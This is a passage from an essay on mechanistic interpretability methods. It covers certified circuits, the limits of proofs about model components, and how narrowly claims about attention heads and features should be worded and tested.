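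Another kind of guarantee concerns the data that researchers use to find a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that circuits for visual concepts such as "African crocodile" depend strongly on the chosen pictures and often fail on other kinds. They developed a method whose circuits provably stay the same when someone edits the collection of pictures used to find them. In tests, these circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, had up to 80% fewer components, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The proof doesn't guarantee that last result, because it covers only edits to the collection.

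None of these proofs shows what a head in an unmodified language model does on all text. Each was made feasible by a compromise, such as using a smaller model, covering a smaller region or changing the original weights.

### Whether the standard is too high

By this standard, researchers have established very little about how any component of a large model behaves on inputs they didn't look at. One might object that a standard almost nobody can meet is useless and would discourage work that has taught people a lot.

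But the standard applies to the wording of a claim, not to the value of the work behind it. Somani includes the set of prompts in his claim, and his result is true and complete as stated. The claim "On prompts from these 15 templates, L10H7 lowers the logit of the right name" was also true in 2022, and later discoveries haven't changed that. This claim is enough for someone who wants to explain how GPT-2 Small handles those prompts. Likewise, a company that uses a model to process a single type of form can test a description on a large sample of those forms without testing it on other inputs.

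A description needs to support a wider claim when it will be used more widely. Someone who removes a head from a general-purpose chatbot affects every conversation, so they need to know what else the head does. Someone who monitors a feature for signs of rare, harmful behaviour relies on the description in the cases that a sample is least likely to contain, so an average over ordinary text is not enough evidence.

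The first step beyond a narrow claim also takes little work. A hundred random examples can show whether a description covers most of what a component does, and 300 without an exception put an upper limit of 1% on how often it does anything else. A check of that size would probably have exposed the mistake about arithmetic. Only the two strongest claims need millions of examples or a proof, and few people need to make them.

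The objection is stronger for simplified models of a component, because their users may have no practical way to list the inputs on which a summary is reliable. They can still state which inputs they tested.

The harder problem is that people repeat a head's short name without the conditions under which it applies. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the model, layers and behaviour before applying any method, which at least prevents them from choosing the scope after seeing the results. But their protocol focuses on one behaviour and tests others only as controls. To support a claim about a component's main role, researchers would also have to examine the component on ordinary text where that behaviour doesn't occur.
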